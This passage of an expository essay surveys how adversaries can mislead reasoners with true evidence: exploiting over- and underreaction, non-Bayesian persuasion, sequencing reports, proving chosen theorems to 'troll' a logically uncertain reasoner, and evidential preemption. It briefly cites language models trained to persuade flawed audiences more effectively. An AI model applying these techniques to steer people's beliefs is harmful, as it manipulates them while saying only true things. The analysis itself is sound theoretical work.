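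Both rules belong to a family that David Grether introduced in 1980 and economists now use widely. The reasoner raises her prior probabilities to a power α and her likelihoods to a power β before combining them. In Bayes' rule both powers are 1, and the two inspectors have β = 2 and β = 1/2.

### Who can be made to lose money

The two errors leave the inspector in very different positions if somebody tries to profit from them. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study an adversary who shares the reasoner's prior and knows how her test works and how she updates. Only she sees the result. He then offers her a set of bets, and she takes the one that looks best to her or declines them all. He can exploit her if, for any sum of money, he can design an offer that makes her expected loss at least that large. Since he can multiply the stakes without changing her choices,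 one offer that gives her an expected loss above zero is enough.

A reasoner overreacts if the correct posterior lies between her prior and her final belief. She underreacts if her final belief lies between her prior and the correct posterior. The inspector who squares overreacts, and the adversary can exploit her with a single bet. He offers her a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the batch is contaminated. After a positive test she values the ticket at $80 and buys it, though it is worth $50. After a negative test she declines. On average she loses $6.40, or $6.4 million if he offers a million tickets as a block. He doesn't need to know her test result, because the correct probability of contamination is never above 0.5, so only an inspector who had overreacted would pay $70.

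An underreacting reasoner can't be exploited. The inspector who takes square roots will pay $10 for the same ticket after a negative result, since she values it at $11 when it is worth $5.88. But she will also buy it after a positive result, when it is worth $50, so on average she gains $10. She avoids an average loss on other bets too, because her belief always lies on the prior's side of the correct one. If a bet wrongly attracts her after one result, it must already have been attractive at her prior, so her gains after other results make up for the loss. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the argument by induction to offers containing any number of bets.

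Good's theorem still holds in the same cases. If we treat the action an underreacting reasoner would have chosen without evidence as declining, and measure the payoffs of her other options relative to it, the result implies that she never does worse on average by looking at the evidence. She may still do less well than she could, for example by refusing a $40 ticket after a positive reading.

So an inspector can violate conservation of expected evidence and still be safe from this adversary. The inspector who takes square roots is one example. An inspector who always moves a third further from her prior than she should would be at 0.6 after a positive and 0.012 after a negative. Her average would be exactly 0.2, as conservation requires, but the adversary could still exploit her with a $55 ticket.

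Her safety depends on what the adversary can see and change. If he could see the reading, he could wait for a positive and offer the underreacting inspector $34 for tickets that she values at $33 but that are worth $50. If he could raise her prior from 0.2 to 0.21, he could exploit her even if she updated perfectly, because a positive reading would then take her to 0.515. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with only two hypotheses and two possible results, a reasoner whose prior is wrong always overreacts to one of the results.

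The claim of "unlimited loss" also needs qualifying when the error is small. An inspector who raises each likelihood ratio to the power 1.01 assigns a probability of 0.5035 after a positive result. She will pay $50.30 for a $100 ticket, and her expected loss is about ten cents per ticket. Someone could ruin her only by getting her to accept enormous stakes. If the stakes are capped, the harm shrinks with the error, so for practical purposes a nearly ideal reasoner with a spending limit has a nearly ideal guarantee.

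People make both errors. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer review evidence that experimental subjects mostly underreact when they know the prior and the strength of the evidence explicitly, whereas professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news. They suggest that underreaction is so common because it is safer. Their theorem shows that underreaction is safer against this kind of adversary, but it doesn't show that people underreact for that reason.

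### A judge who squares likelihood ratios

Besides making a reasoner lose bets, an adversary may want to give it a particular belief, as the prosecutor did when he designed an investigation that led an ideal judge to convict 60% of defendants. To work out what he can do with a flawed judge, he needs a way to search through all possible investigations. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that the usual method still works for a large class of flawed rules for updating beliefs.

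The method for an ideal judge starts with a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's posterior. He can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to her prior, so his best payoff is the height, at that prior, of the lowest concave curve on or above the graph. Economists call this method concavification.

De Clippel and Zhang consider rules that systematically distort beliefs. Under such a rule, the judge's new belief is a fixed function of her prior and the posterior that a correct reasoner would have reached. An investigation still produces correct posteriors that average to the prior, however the judge distorts them. So the prosecutor can redraw the graph to show the payoff from this judge's action at each correct posterior, and then find the concave curve as before.

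Suppose the judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, convicts at 0.5 and squares every likelihood ratio. The squared ratio has to be 7/3 to move her odds from 3:7 to even, so an incriminating report needs a likelihood ratio of only about 1.53. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and about 65% of innocent ones. The judge therefore convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 76%, of all defendants.

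| | Convicted | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 60% | 30 | 70 |
| Judge who squares | 76% | 46 | 54 |
| Judge who takes square roots | 43% | 13 | 87 |

Without an investigation, all three judges would be right 70 times in 100, so the judge who squares would do much better by refusing the prosecutor's evidence. The judge who takes roots gains from the evidence because she forces the prosecutor to bring stronger evidence.

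The old limit on how often he can succeed still applies, with one change. Let c be the lowest correct posterior at which her distorted belief reaches the target. If her belief rises whenever the correct posterior does, he can succeed with probability at most p/c, where p is her prior. For the judge who squares, c is about 0.396, so the limit is 0.3/0.396, or about 76%. The effect is bigger for extreme beliefs. The ideal inspector can become 99% sure that a clean batch is contaminated at most one time in 396. That limit rises to about one in 20 if she squares and falls to about one in 157,000 if she takes roots.

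These limits change gradually with the size of the error. A judge who raises likelihood ratios to the power 1.01 convicts 60.3% of defendants instead of 60%.

In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) compare errors in the prior with errors in the likelihoods. Distorting the prior doesn't qualitatively change the form of the persuader's best policy, but the policy depends heavily on whether the function that distorts the likelihoods curves upwards, like squaring, or downwards, like taking roots.

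A persuader does not always prefer a flawed audience, and a judge who never changes her mind is the worst one he could face. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two rules in their class can be ranked across all possible combinations of aims, as long as each rule sends different correct posteriors to different beliefs. For example, a prosecutor would rather face a judge who squares, while an adviser who wants her to reach the right verdict would rather she updated correctly.

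### A test that says nothing about contamination

So far the inspector has had only two hypotheses, and with more the limits can disappear. De Clippel and Zhang identify a warning sign. If two reports would each lead a reasoner to take the same action, they can be replaced with a single recommendation to take it. An ideal reasoner will still take the action, but a reasoner who squares likelihoods may not if there are three or more hypotheses.

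Suppose the inspector divides her 0.2 for contamination equally between bacteria and mould. A new test identifies the right one if the batch is contaminated and returns one of the two at random if it is clean. The test therefore carries no information about whether the batch is contaminated, and an ideal inspector would stay at 0.2. A result of "bacteria" rules out mould and is twice as likely from a batch with bacteria as from a clean one. An inspector who squares this likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of bacteria against a clean batch by 4 instead of 2. The odds rise from 1:8 to 1:2, so her probability of contamination becomes 1/3. A result of "mould" would also have raised it to 1/3.

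The effect grows with the number of kinds of contamination. Suppose she spreads her 0.2 probability of contamination evenly over 396 strains, and the test names the right strain for a contaminated batch and a random one for a clean batch. She then ends up 99% sure of contamination every time. The limit of one in 20 no longer holds, because it covered only evidence about two hypotheses. If she first added up the strains and then squared the single ratio for contamination as a whole, which is 1, her belief would stay at 0.2. Her conclusion therefore depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities, when it shouldn't.

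The inspector who takes square roots can also be exploited in this example. Whether the test names bacteria or mould, her probability of contamination falls to 0.15, so she will pay $84 for a ticket worth $80 that pays $100 if the batch is clean. With two hypotheses she always underreacts, but with three her belief can leave the line between her prior and the correct posterior, and the guarantee against exploitation holds only if she stays on that line. An inspector who moves halfway from her prior to the correct posterior always stays on it, however many hypotheses she has. The test can't move her probability of contamination away from 0.2, because it wouldn't move a correct reasoner's either.

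### Giving the evidence in instalments

An ideal reasoner reaches the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. A flawed reasoner may not, so an adversary who controls the timing may gain another way to influence her. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) identifies when controlling the timing gives no advantage. The paper considers updating rules that systematically distort beliefs, vary continuously, never send two correct posteriors to the same belief, respond to conclusive evidence in the same way whatever the prior, and never rule out possibilities that the correct posterior leaves open. For such rules, timing makes no difference to any persuader exactly when the rule is divisible, meaning that the reasoner reaches the same belief whether she takes two pieces of evidence together or one after the other.

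Squaring is divisible, because the square of a product is the product of the squares, and the same is true of taking roots. The prosecutor therefore can't get beyond 76% by handing his results one at a time to the judge who squares.

Neglecting the prior is much more dangerous. Suppose a judge weighs each report correctly but takes the square root of her prior odds whenever she updates. An empty report, which is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, moves her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.40. A second moves it to 0.45, and further ones bring it as close to 0.5 as the prosecutor likes. With a single report he can get 76% of defendants convicted. With five empty reports followed by a well-chosen sixth, he can get 99%. Kobayashi remarks that such extreme outcomes seem unnatural in some contexts, and that avoiding them may mean limiting the number of steps or using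 a different rule. This is a fair objection if the example is meant to describe real judges, who would probably notice that the reports were empty. But the example also shows that a rule that looks mildly biased in a single update can be disastrous when someone else decides how often the reasoner updates.

Even the inspector who moves halfway to the correct posterior can be manipulated by a sequence of reports. After any single report, her belief that the batch is contaminated stays at 0.2 on average. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show how to shift that average by deciding after each report whether to send another. Suppose a supplier's rival has a perfect test. If the batch is clean, he reports that once, and she moves to 0.1. If it is contaminated, he reports that repeatedly, and she moves to 0.6, then 0.8, 0.9 and so on towards certainty. Her average belief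 approaches 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, though every report is true and conclusive.

Azrieli and Das return to the prosecutor, now facing a judge who starts with a 0.25 probability of guilt and moves only halfway to the Bayesian posterior after each report. With one report, he can get a third of defendants convicted. But a report that proves innocence only lowers her probability to 0.125, so he can try again. Suppose a second investigation always incriminates the guilty and wrongly incriminates one innocent defendant in 49. An incriminating result would then raise her probability to 0.5, which is enough to convict. This raises the conviction rate from 33.3% to 34.7%, and he can do better with many small, nearly accurate tests whose occasional errors add up.

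Their general result concerns reasoners who never rule anything out but would be convinced by enough repetition of the same evidence. When such a reasoner has two options and the persuader always wants her to choose the same one, the persuader gains from sequences in every case if and only if her prior always lies within the range of beliefs that a report might give her.

However long the prosecutor continues, the overall conviction rate still can't exceed 62.5%, compared with 50% for an ideal judge. When the defendant is innocent, honest reports don't raise an ideal judge's belief in guilt on average, and the same is true of a judge who moves only part of the way. Her average belief in guilt for innocent defendants therefore stays at or below 0.25, so it can reach 0.5 for at most half of them. Even if she convicts every guilty defendant, the overall rate is at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

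### An existing flaw in place of rule manipulation

Two adversaries could each use the test for 396 strains to make an inspector 99% sure of contamination. One starts with an ideal inspector, changes her update rule so that she squares likelihoods, and then shows her the test result. The other finds an inspector who already squares likelihoods and shows her the same result. By the definitions used here, the second adversary has only manipulated evidence, and he hasn't lied, since he ran a real test and told her its true error rates. But he could not have moved an ideal inspector's belief by showing her that test, and would have had to change her update rule first.

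A defender who wants to limit such an adversary therefore has to know the inspector's actual rule. If the rule systematically distorts beliefs, the defender can use concavification, as the adversary would, to find out how much the adversary could achieve with a single report. De Clippel and Zhang extend the method to a persuader who is unsure which of several rules he faces. The method doesn't cover some mistakes, such as treating several copies of one report as independent evidence, because the reasoner's belief then depends on how the evidence was presented as well as on what it supports.

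Knowing about such flaws seems to help persuaders in practice. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained small language models to persuade in games based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Models trained against audiences with various update rules produced an average change in belief 2.5% to 12% larger than models trained only against Bayesian audiences.

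An adversary who relies on an existing flaw is still more limited than one who can alter the rule, because he can't choose the flaw. The strain test doesn't affect an inspector who moves halfway, nor does a string of empty reports affect one who squares. But banning one of these tests only forces him to look for another that works on the same inspector, whereas correcting her rule would make all of them useless.

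## Arguments and proofs: true statements that act on the reasoning

The inspector who squared her likelihood ratios misjudged the strength of her readings, but she saw everything they implied. Suppose instead that she weighs evidence correctly but hasn't worked out everything that follows from what she knows. A control program runs the tanks in a food plant, and she has to judge whether it will ever let cleaning fluid into the food. She has the complete code and knows every input the program will get, so the answer follows by arithmetic from what she knows, and an ideal reasoner would be certain of it. The inspector can run the program for a while and look for a proof, but after that she has to guess.

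A proof can't change an ideal reasoner's beliefs, because she is already certain of every theorem, and conditionalizing on a certainty changes nothing. *Logical Induction* (2016) notes that she must be as sure of a theorem as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The usual measures of information also assume unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that, on those measures, no calculation can add information to a set of data, and the order of the data makes no difference. For an observer with limited computing power, calculation can add information and order can matter. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks as unpredictable to her as coin flips, although a short program produces it.

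### Twenty digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how proofs change a limited reasoner's estimate. The task is to add up the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Someone who hasn't calculated any of the twenty digits should expect 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises her estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After she has seen all twenty proofs, her estimate is 78, the correct sum.

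A reasoner who reads a proof learns nothing that she couldn't have worked out alone. Christiano and colleagues describe her estimate as that of an observer who has done only the computations in the arguments she has seen. A proof is therefore an input, because it reaches her from outside and she can check it, but it also changes how much she has computed.

They want such a reasoner to obey a version of conservation of expected evidence. Before she considers an argument, her best guess of her later estimate should equal her current one. At 90 she meets this requirement, because she has no idea whether the first proof will raise or lower her estimate.

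That doesn't protect her from someone who picks the proofs. The first proof happened to move her away from 78, and a person who knows all the digits can do the same on purpose. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If he proves only those nine, her estimate is 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, and if he proves only the other eleven, it is 58.5.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) expect valid arguments to sometimes push even an ideal reasoner the wrong way, and they think someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. They would settle for a weaker guarantee, that once the reasoner has seen a good argument for an estimate that mathematicians would be surprised to revise, no collection of further arguments should move her far from it, even one chosen to mislead her. They believe every fully precise method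 so far would also accept spurious arguments for wrong conclusions.

### The trolling theorem

With only twenty digits, the damage is limited, and it ends when she has seen every proof. A reasoner with opinions about all of arithmetic may have no such protection, as Abram Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Demski calls an adversary who misleads by proving true theorems a troll. The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner who gives a probability to every sentence in the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. It rests on four assumptions:

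- A program can compute her probabilities.
- They respect the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A sentence and its negation sum to 1, for example, but she needn't see any consequence that takes more than this logic to derive.
- She gives no theorem a probability of zero.
- When somebody proves a theorem to her, she conditionalizes on it.

Let x be any sentence whose probability she puts strictly between 0 and 1, such as "the control program never lets cleaning fluid in". A troll can choose theorems that drive her probability of x as low or as high as he likes.

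To lower it, he needs a theorem y that she considers at most 50% likely if x is true. Suppose there were none. Then, given x, she would assign every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%, since the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program that computed these probabilities could sort sentences into two piles, with all the theorems in one and all the refutable sentences in the other.

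No program can do that. If one could, we could write a sentence of arithmetic that means "the program puts this sentence in the refutable pile". If the program puts it there, the sentence is true and we can prove it in arithmetic by retracing the program's steps, so it belongs with the theorems. If the program puts it with the theorems, the sentence is false and we can refute it in the same way. Either way, the program sorts it wrongly, so a suitable y must exist, and the troll can find it by searching.

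He then proves "x implies y", which is a theorem because y is. Suppose the inspector gives x a probability of 0.8 and thinks y is 50% likely whether or not x is true:

| | y true | y false |
|---|---|---|
| x true | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| x false | 0.10 | 0.10 |

"x implies y" rules out only the case in which x is true and y is false. She strikes out that cell, which leaves 0.40 for x and 0.20 against it, so her odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. In general,

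$$\frac{P(x \mid x \to y)}{P(\text{not-}x \mid x \to y)} = \frac{P(x \text{ and } y)}{P(\text{not-}x)} = P(y \mid x) \times \frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not-}x)}.$$

The proof multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x), which is at most one half. Her new probabilities satisfy the same four assumptions, so unless x has already dropped to zero he can find another theorem and repeat the trick. If each theorem exactly halves the odds, she moves as follows:

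| Theorems shown | Odds of x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 to 128 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1 to 256 | 0.0039 |

The control program may be perfectly safe, and everything he has told her is true.

To raise her probability of x, he finds a theorem that she considers at most 50% likely if x is false, and proves that not-x implies it. This at least doubles her odds of x. Twenty such proofs would raise her probability from 0.0039 to more than 0.999, and then he could start lowering it again. He can repeat this forever if her probability of x never reaches 0 or 1. Demski shows that some sentences never reach either value in a variant where the reasoner conditionalizes on the existence of a proof. If every sentence eventually did, we could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting for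 each to reach 0 or 1. No algorithm can do this.

Mathematicians sometimes respond to implications in this way. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning this may make someone less confident of the axiom.

The inspector's case is different because the troll hides from her that y is a theorem and tells her only that x implies y. If he also proved y, she would strike out the 0.10 for "x false, y false" as well, and her odds would return to 4 to 1. Proving y does not always undo the damage, though. If she had thought y much less likely given x than given not-x, learning y would still count against x. A person who read his proof that x implies y would probably notice that it establishes y without using x, whereas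 the reasoner in the theorem takes in only the conclusion.

### Why conservation doesn't help her

The inspector obeys conservation of expected evidence throughout. Before the first proof, she gives "x implies y" a probability of 0.6. Learning that it is true would lower her probability of x to 0.667, and learning that it is false would raise it to 1, because an implication can be false only when its first part is true. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which matches her probability of x before the proof. But y is a theorem, so the implication could never have turned out false and raised her probability to 1.

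Like the inspector who gave no probability to a stuck device, she has left out the truth, but she can't fix that by adding a hypothesis. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the problems of reasoners smaller than the world they reason about, no computable probabilities are consistent with everything that a rich enough theory implies. A reasoner of this kind therefore starts with no fully correct hypothesis, and conditionalizing on more and more theorems can make her beliefs swing wildly. A bookmaker who has worked out consequences that she hasn't can also exploit her by offering bets that he knows she will lose.

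The troll doesn't have to search for suitable theorems. Demski later found, again for the variant about the existence of proofs, that the troll can go through all the theorems of arithmetic in turn, showing each time that x implies the next one. The reason is easiest to see in the simple version. After n proofs, the troll has multiplied the inspector's original odds on x by the probability she originally gave to all n theorems being true together, supposing x. As n grows, this probability shrinks to zero, because no computable beliefs give a positive chance to all the theorems of arithmetic at once. An inspector who could predict all his proofs would still end up rejecting x.

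She would be safe if she had proved each theorem before he showed it to her, since she would have nothing to update on. But her own search for proofs could also happen to follow a misleading order, and Demski worries more about reasoners misleading themselves this way than about trolls.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It gives every sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then repeatedly draws a sentence at random according to these weights and adds it to a list, unless it contradicts the list by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. The reasoner treats this endless list as the order in which she will learn truths, whether by proof or by observation. Her probability for x is the chance that x appears on the list.

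When a troll's third announcement is "x implies y", the reasoner conditionalizes on that sentence being third on the list. The trolling theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that she conditionalizes on the sentence itself.

As long as the announcements leave x undecided, the chance that the next sentence drawn is x is at least the weight of x, and the chance that it is not-x is at least the weight of not-x. If each has a weight of 0.05, her probability of x stays between 0.05 and 0.95 whatever the troll proves. Each proof that x implies some y can still lower that probability, because not-y would now rule x out if it were drawn first. But the weights of all the sentences add up to only 1, so the sentences that would rule x out can never reduce its probability to zero.

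Her probability of any sentence x also converges. Suppose x has a weight of 0.01, and a finite set of sentences includes x and carries all but 0.0001 of the total weight. She considers it at least 99% likely that the list will decide x before any sentence from outside the set comes up, so what x implies about outside sentences hardly affects her probability of x. The sentences inside the set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, and the announcements can rule out each combination only once. After they rule out the last one they ever will, her probability of x can move only slightly. A larger finite set limits this movement more tightly, which is why her probability converges.

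The value it converges to depends only on which sentences the world eventually announces, whatever their order. If the world announces every theorem of arithmetic, her beliefs become consistent with arithmetic in the limit. A program can compute her probabilities to any accuracy at every stage. (Logical induction, a more general theory of beliefs about mathematics, also resists trolls, though its reasoners don't conditionalize.)

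In practice, the floor gives almost all sentences little protection. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and the floor for every other sentence is below 1%. A commenter who raised this objection added that some infinite families of sentences seem alike, such as "the program is safe at step 1", "the program is safe at step 2" and so on, so it would be unnatural to protect only a few of them. Convergence does hold for every sentence, so the troll can't make her probability for any sentence swing for ever, but he may be able to mislead her about nearly all of arithmetic for a very long time.

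Eisenstat's reasoner also never notices that she is dealing with a troll. After a thousand announcements of the form "x implies something", she still expects the next one to be drawn at random with the original weights. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the construction by letting the sampling respect constraints other than propositional consistency, such as trust in the output of a particular program. This makes her better at mathematics, but she still learns nothing about the speaker.

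### Allowing for the speaker's choice of proofs

In the digits example, the reasoner can improve her estimate by considering which digits the speaker chooses to prove. If she knows that he proves every digit of 5 or more and no others, she can infer that the remaining eleven are between 0 and 4, with an average of about 2. Her estimate is then 60 + 22 = 82 instead of 109.5, and the true total is 78. She would make the same correction for someone who reports only the heads in a series of coin flips.

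A reasoner who expects a troll to argue against x need not become less confident in x when he does, unless his arguments are surprisingly strong. Somebody suggested this defence in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Demski liked the idea but had not found a good way to model it.

Demski returned to the problem in a 2020 post, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, and derived a conflict between two things that a listener might reasonably want. The listener hears a speaker make an endless series of claims, and she has separate probabilities for a claim X and for "the speaker claims X at time t". She wants to treat him as honest, so that her probability of X is 1 given that he claims it. She also wants to be able to learn how he chooses what to say, so that if he follows a rule that a program could carry out, she eventually gives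 that rule a probability above 0.5.

Suppose his rule is to list all the theorems of arithmetic, and only those, in an order that a program can generate. After finitely many remarks, she gives this rule a probability of more than 0.5. Under the rule, he will claim any theorem T at some definite time, perhaps billions of remarks from now. She must therefore already give more than 0.5 to his claiming T at that time and, since she considers him honest, to T itself. If her probabilities for a claim and its negation never sum to more than 1, she gives every refutable sentence less than 0.5. A program that computed her beliefs could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So no listener whose beliefs a program can compute can do everything she wanted.

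Commenters disagreed about what the result shows. One asked why the listener couldn't believe in the rule but be wrong about which sentences are theorems, and so give a 1% chance to the speaker claiming T and 99% to him claiming its negation. Demski answered that a Bayesian can't be in the position of not yet having worked out what a hypothesis implies. If the hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim T, then the probability of that claim given the hypothesis is 1, however long the derivation.

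The commenter then objected that the trouble comes from wanting to know everything the speaker will ever say, and has little to do with honesty or filtering. Demski replied that the requirements are impossible only in combination. Demski seems right. A listener can have a perfect model of the speaker in the sense that she can compute what he will say at any given time. That doesn't tell her whether he will ever claim T, because she might have to search through his future remarks forever. Her trust in his honesty removes the need for that search, because it forces her probability of T up now, and a program can read that probability.

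But the commenter is right about filtering, since the speaker in the proof eventually states every theorem and so withholds nothing. Demski conceded that the result is perhaps better understood as showing that Eisenstat's prior can't easily gain a richer ability to learn. The result still bears indirectly on filtered evidence. Someone who hears selected truths is usually advised to consider many hypotheses about how the speaker selects them, and the result limits how far a computable reasoner can follow that advice. It doesn't rule out considering a narrower set of hypotheses, as in the example of the digits.

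Demski admitted that the post lacked a practical example, and *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offers one. News sources belong to two camps, each trying to win over a reader who doesn't know how reliable any source is. If either camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. Yet both camps include reliable sources who report selected facts accurately. To weigh all the sources properly, she has to compare combinations of which ones are reliable. With twenty sources, each either reliable or not, there are more than a million combinations, even before she considers what each source might have left out. The difficulty comes from the amount of computation and doesn't depend on a theorem about arithmetic, so it is probably closer to what real readers face.

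### Input or change to the reasoner

So far, the inspector's new belief has depended on her prior p, the evidence e and her update rule u. For a reasoner who isn't logically omniscient, we have to add what she has computed so far, c:

$$\text{new belief} = u(p, c, e).$$

An ideal reasoner has computed everything, so c never changes and we can leave it out. When the inspector receives a proof as part of e, it changes c. By the definitions used here, the troll is still manipulating evidence, because he affects her only through what she observes and leaves her prior and update rule alone.

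However, the limits on evidence manipulation no longer hold. The inspector initially gave a probability of 0.2 that the program lets cleaning fluid in. Even if the program is safe, nine well-chosen theorems raise that to more than 0.99 every time, whereas an adversary could do this to an ideal reasoner who knew his policy at most one time in 396. A guarantee that he can tell her only true things that she can check therefore protects her much less than it would protect an ideal reasoner.

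An adversary could also change c without giving the inspector any input. Suppose she has learned both "x implies y" and y, so her probability of x is back at 0.8. If a drug made her forget the proof of y but not the implication, her probability of x would fall to 0.67, as it did after the troll's first proof. In either case, a colleague could repair the damage by proving y to her. To prevent a repeat, she would need a more complete source of proofs against the troll, who withheld the proof of y, and a safer memory against the drug, which erased it.

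Proving something to a person need not be like drugging her. Einstein's derivation of Mercury's orbit changed what he had computed, and it improved his beliefs. The line between evidence and reasoning can also remain when a reasoner is imperfect. If an adversary raises the inspector's prior for contamination from 0.2 to 0.8, further mathematics won't bring it down, because 0.8 is a coherent prior. If he instead misleads her by choosing which theorems to prove, further mathematics may undo the effect.

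Whether the troll's influence lasts depends on how the reasoner updates. With Eisenstat's prior, her beliefs converge to the same limit regardless of the order in which she sees the theorems, so the troll's influence fades once she has seen the ones he held back. If she conditionalizes on the theorems directly, her beliefs may have no such limit, and different orders can lead to permanently different beliefs. It is then hard even to say what the troll has distorted, because there is no belief she would have reached regardless of the order of the proofs.

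## Messages that change how later evidence is weighed

The troll changed the inspector's belief with every theorem he proved. A speaker can also change how she will weigh the next report about a batch without changing the inspector's current belief about it. Philosophers have studied this mainly in politics and the media, where few speakers control everything their audience hears, and many want to prepare that audience for what their opponents will say.

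### Sources left out and sources discredited

Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant sources, often by accident. Someone who gets her news from friends will hear mostly from people who resemble her. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because they have come to see outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. Members must accept certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

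Hearing an outside source may be enough to correct someone in a bubble, because she has no particular reason to dismiss it, but someone in an echo chamber can hear the same source every day without changing her mind. Nguyen therefore objects to studies that find liberals and conservatives visiting the same news sites and conclude that echo chambers don't exist, since that finding is evidence only against bubbles.

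A bubble limits the evidence its members get and can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. In Nguyen's example, someone chooses advisers because they favour the Paleo diet, then takes their agreement about the diet as support for it. An echo chamber changes the likelihood ratio that its members attach to what outsiders tell them. Nguyen points out that this can be reasonable, since an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to distrust most people.

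### A warning about a rival laboratory

The philosopher Endre Begby, in *Evidential Preemption* (2021), describes how a single message can change the way a hearer weighs later evidence. In evidential preemption, a speaker makes a claim and warns his hearer that other people will try to persuade her otherwise. He may discredit those people in advance or only mention their view.

Suppose the inspector has had one positive reading from her own kit, so she gives contamination a probability of 0.5. A rival laboratory is about to test the same batch, and its error rates are the same as hers. A negative report should take her back to 0.2. Before it arrives, a speaker tells her that the laboratory will report "negative" whatever the truth. If she gives his claim a probability of w, the likelihood ratio of a negative report is

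$$\frac{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{contaminated})}{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{w + 0.2(1-w)}{w + 0.8(1-w)}.$$

The report has its full effect when w is 0 and the ratio is 1/4, and no effect when w is 1 and the ratio is 1.

The value of w depends on what she thinks of the speaker. Suppose that before he spoke, she thought there was a 5% chance the laboratory was rigged in this way. She thinks he is either an informant, who knows the facts and would warn her only if it was rigged, or a slanderer, who would warn her either way.

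| Chance that he is an informant, before the warning | Chance that he is an informant, after the warning | Chance that the laboratory is rigged, after the warning | Contamination, after a negative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The warning is weak unless she trusts him almost completely. Rigged laboratories are rare, so an accusation is often stronger evidence against the accuser than against the laboratory. If her trust in him starts at 90%, it drops to 31% as soon as he speaks. If she is right about how speakers behave, the usual limit on persuasion also applies, so he can raise her confidence that the laboratory is rigged from 5% to 84% at most about one time in 17.

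The same warning works better if she already suspects the laboratory. If she thought there was a 50% chance that it was rigged and trusted the speaker 90%, a negative report would leave her at 0.49, compared with 0.40 without the warning. Most of her resistance to the report therefore comes from her existing suspicion. Begby expects preemption to work best where people already think the two sides are hostile to each other.

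When the laboratory reports a negative, it also confirms the speaker's prediction. In the 90% row, the chance that he is an informant goes back up from 0.31 to 0.46. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism and gives the toy example of a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will call the group a cult. Each outsider who calls it a cult makes the leader look more reliable.

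Because of this effect, a contrary report can even make an ideal reasoner more confident of the claim it contradicts. Suppose the speaker tells the inspector that the batch is contaminated and that the laboratory will report a negative regardless. She initially gives each claim a probability of 0.5. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he would say this only if both claims were true, and a 10% chance that he would say it whether or not they were. His statement raises her probability of contamination to 0.846. The laboratory's negative report then raises it to 0.850, because the report makes her trust him more, and this slightly outweighs its direct evidence against contamination.

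Real believers can go much further. Nguyen describes Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. A member of the online forum that promoted it took a rifle into the restaurant, found no captive children, and surrendered to the police. Other members decided that he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy.

### When the speaker only predicts disagreement

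Begby thinks a speaker can weaken later evidence without accusing anybody, just by mentioning the opposing view while asserting his own. A book chapter also titled *Evidential Preemption* calls the result epistemic inoculation, meaning that the contrary testimony has lost its force when it arrives because the hearer has already conditionalized on it.

*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) rejects Begby's two arguments that a hearer can be justified in giving less weight to evidence she was told to expect. The first is that if she is justified in trusting a speaker's conclusion, she is also justified in trusting his assessment of all the evidence, including the evidence he told her to expect. The second is that expected evidence should change her beliefs less than surprising evidence.

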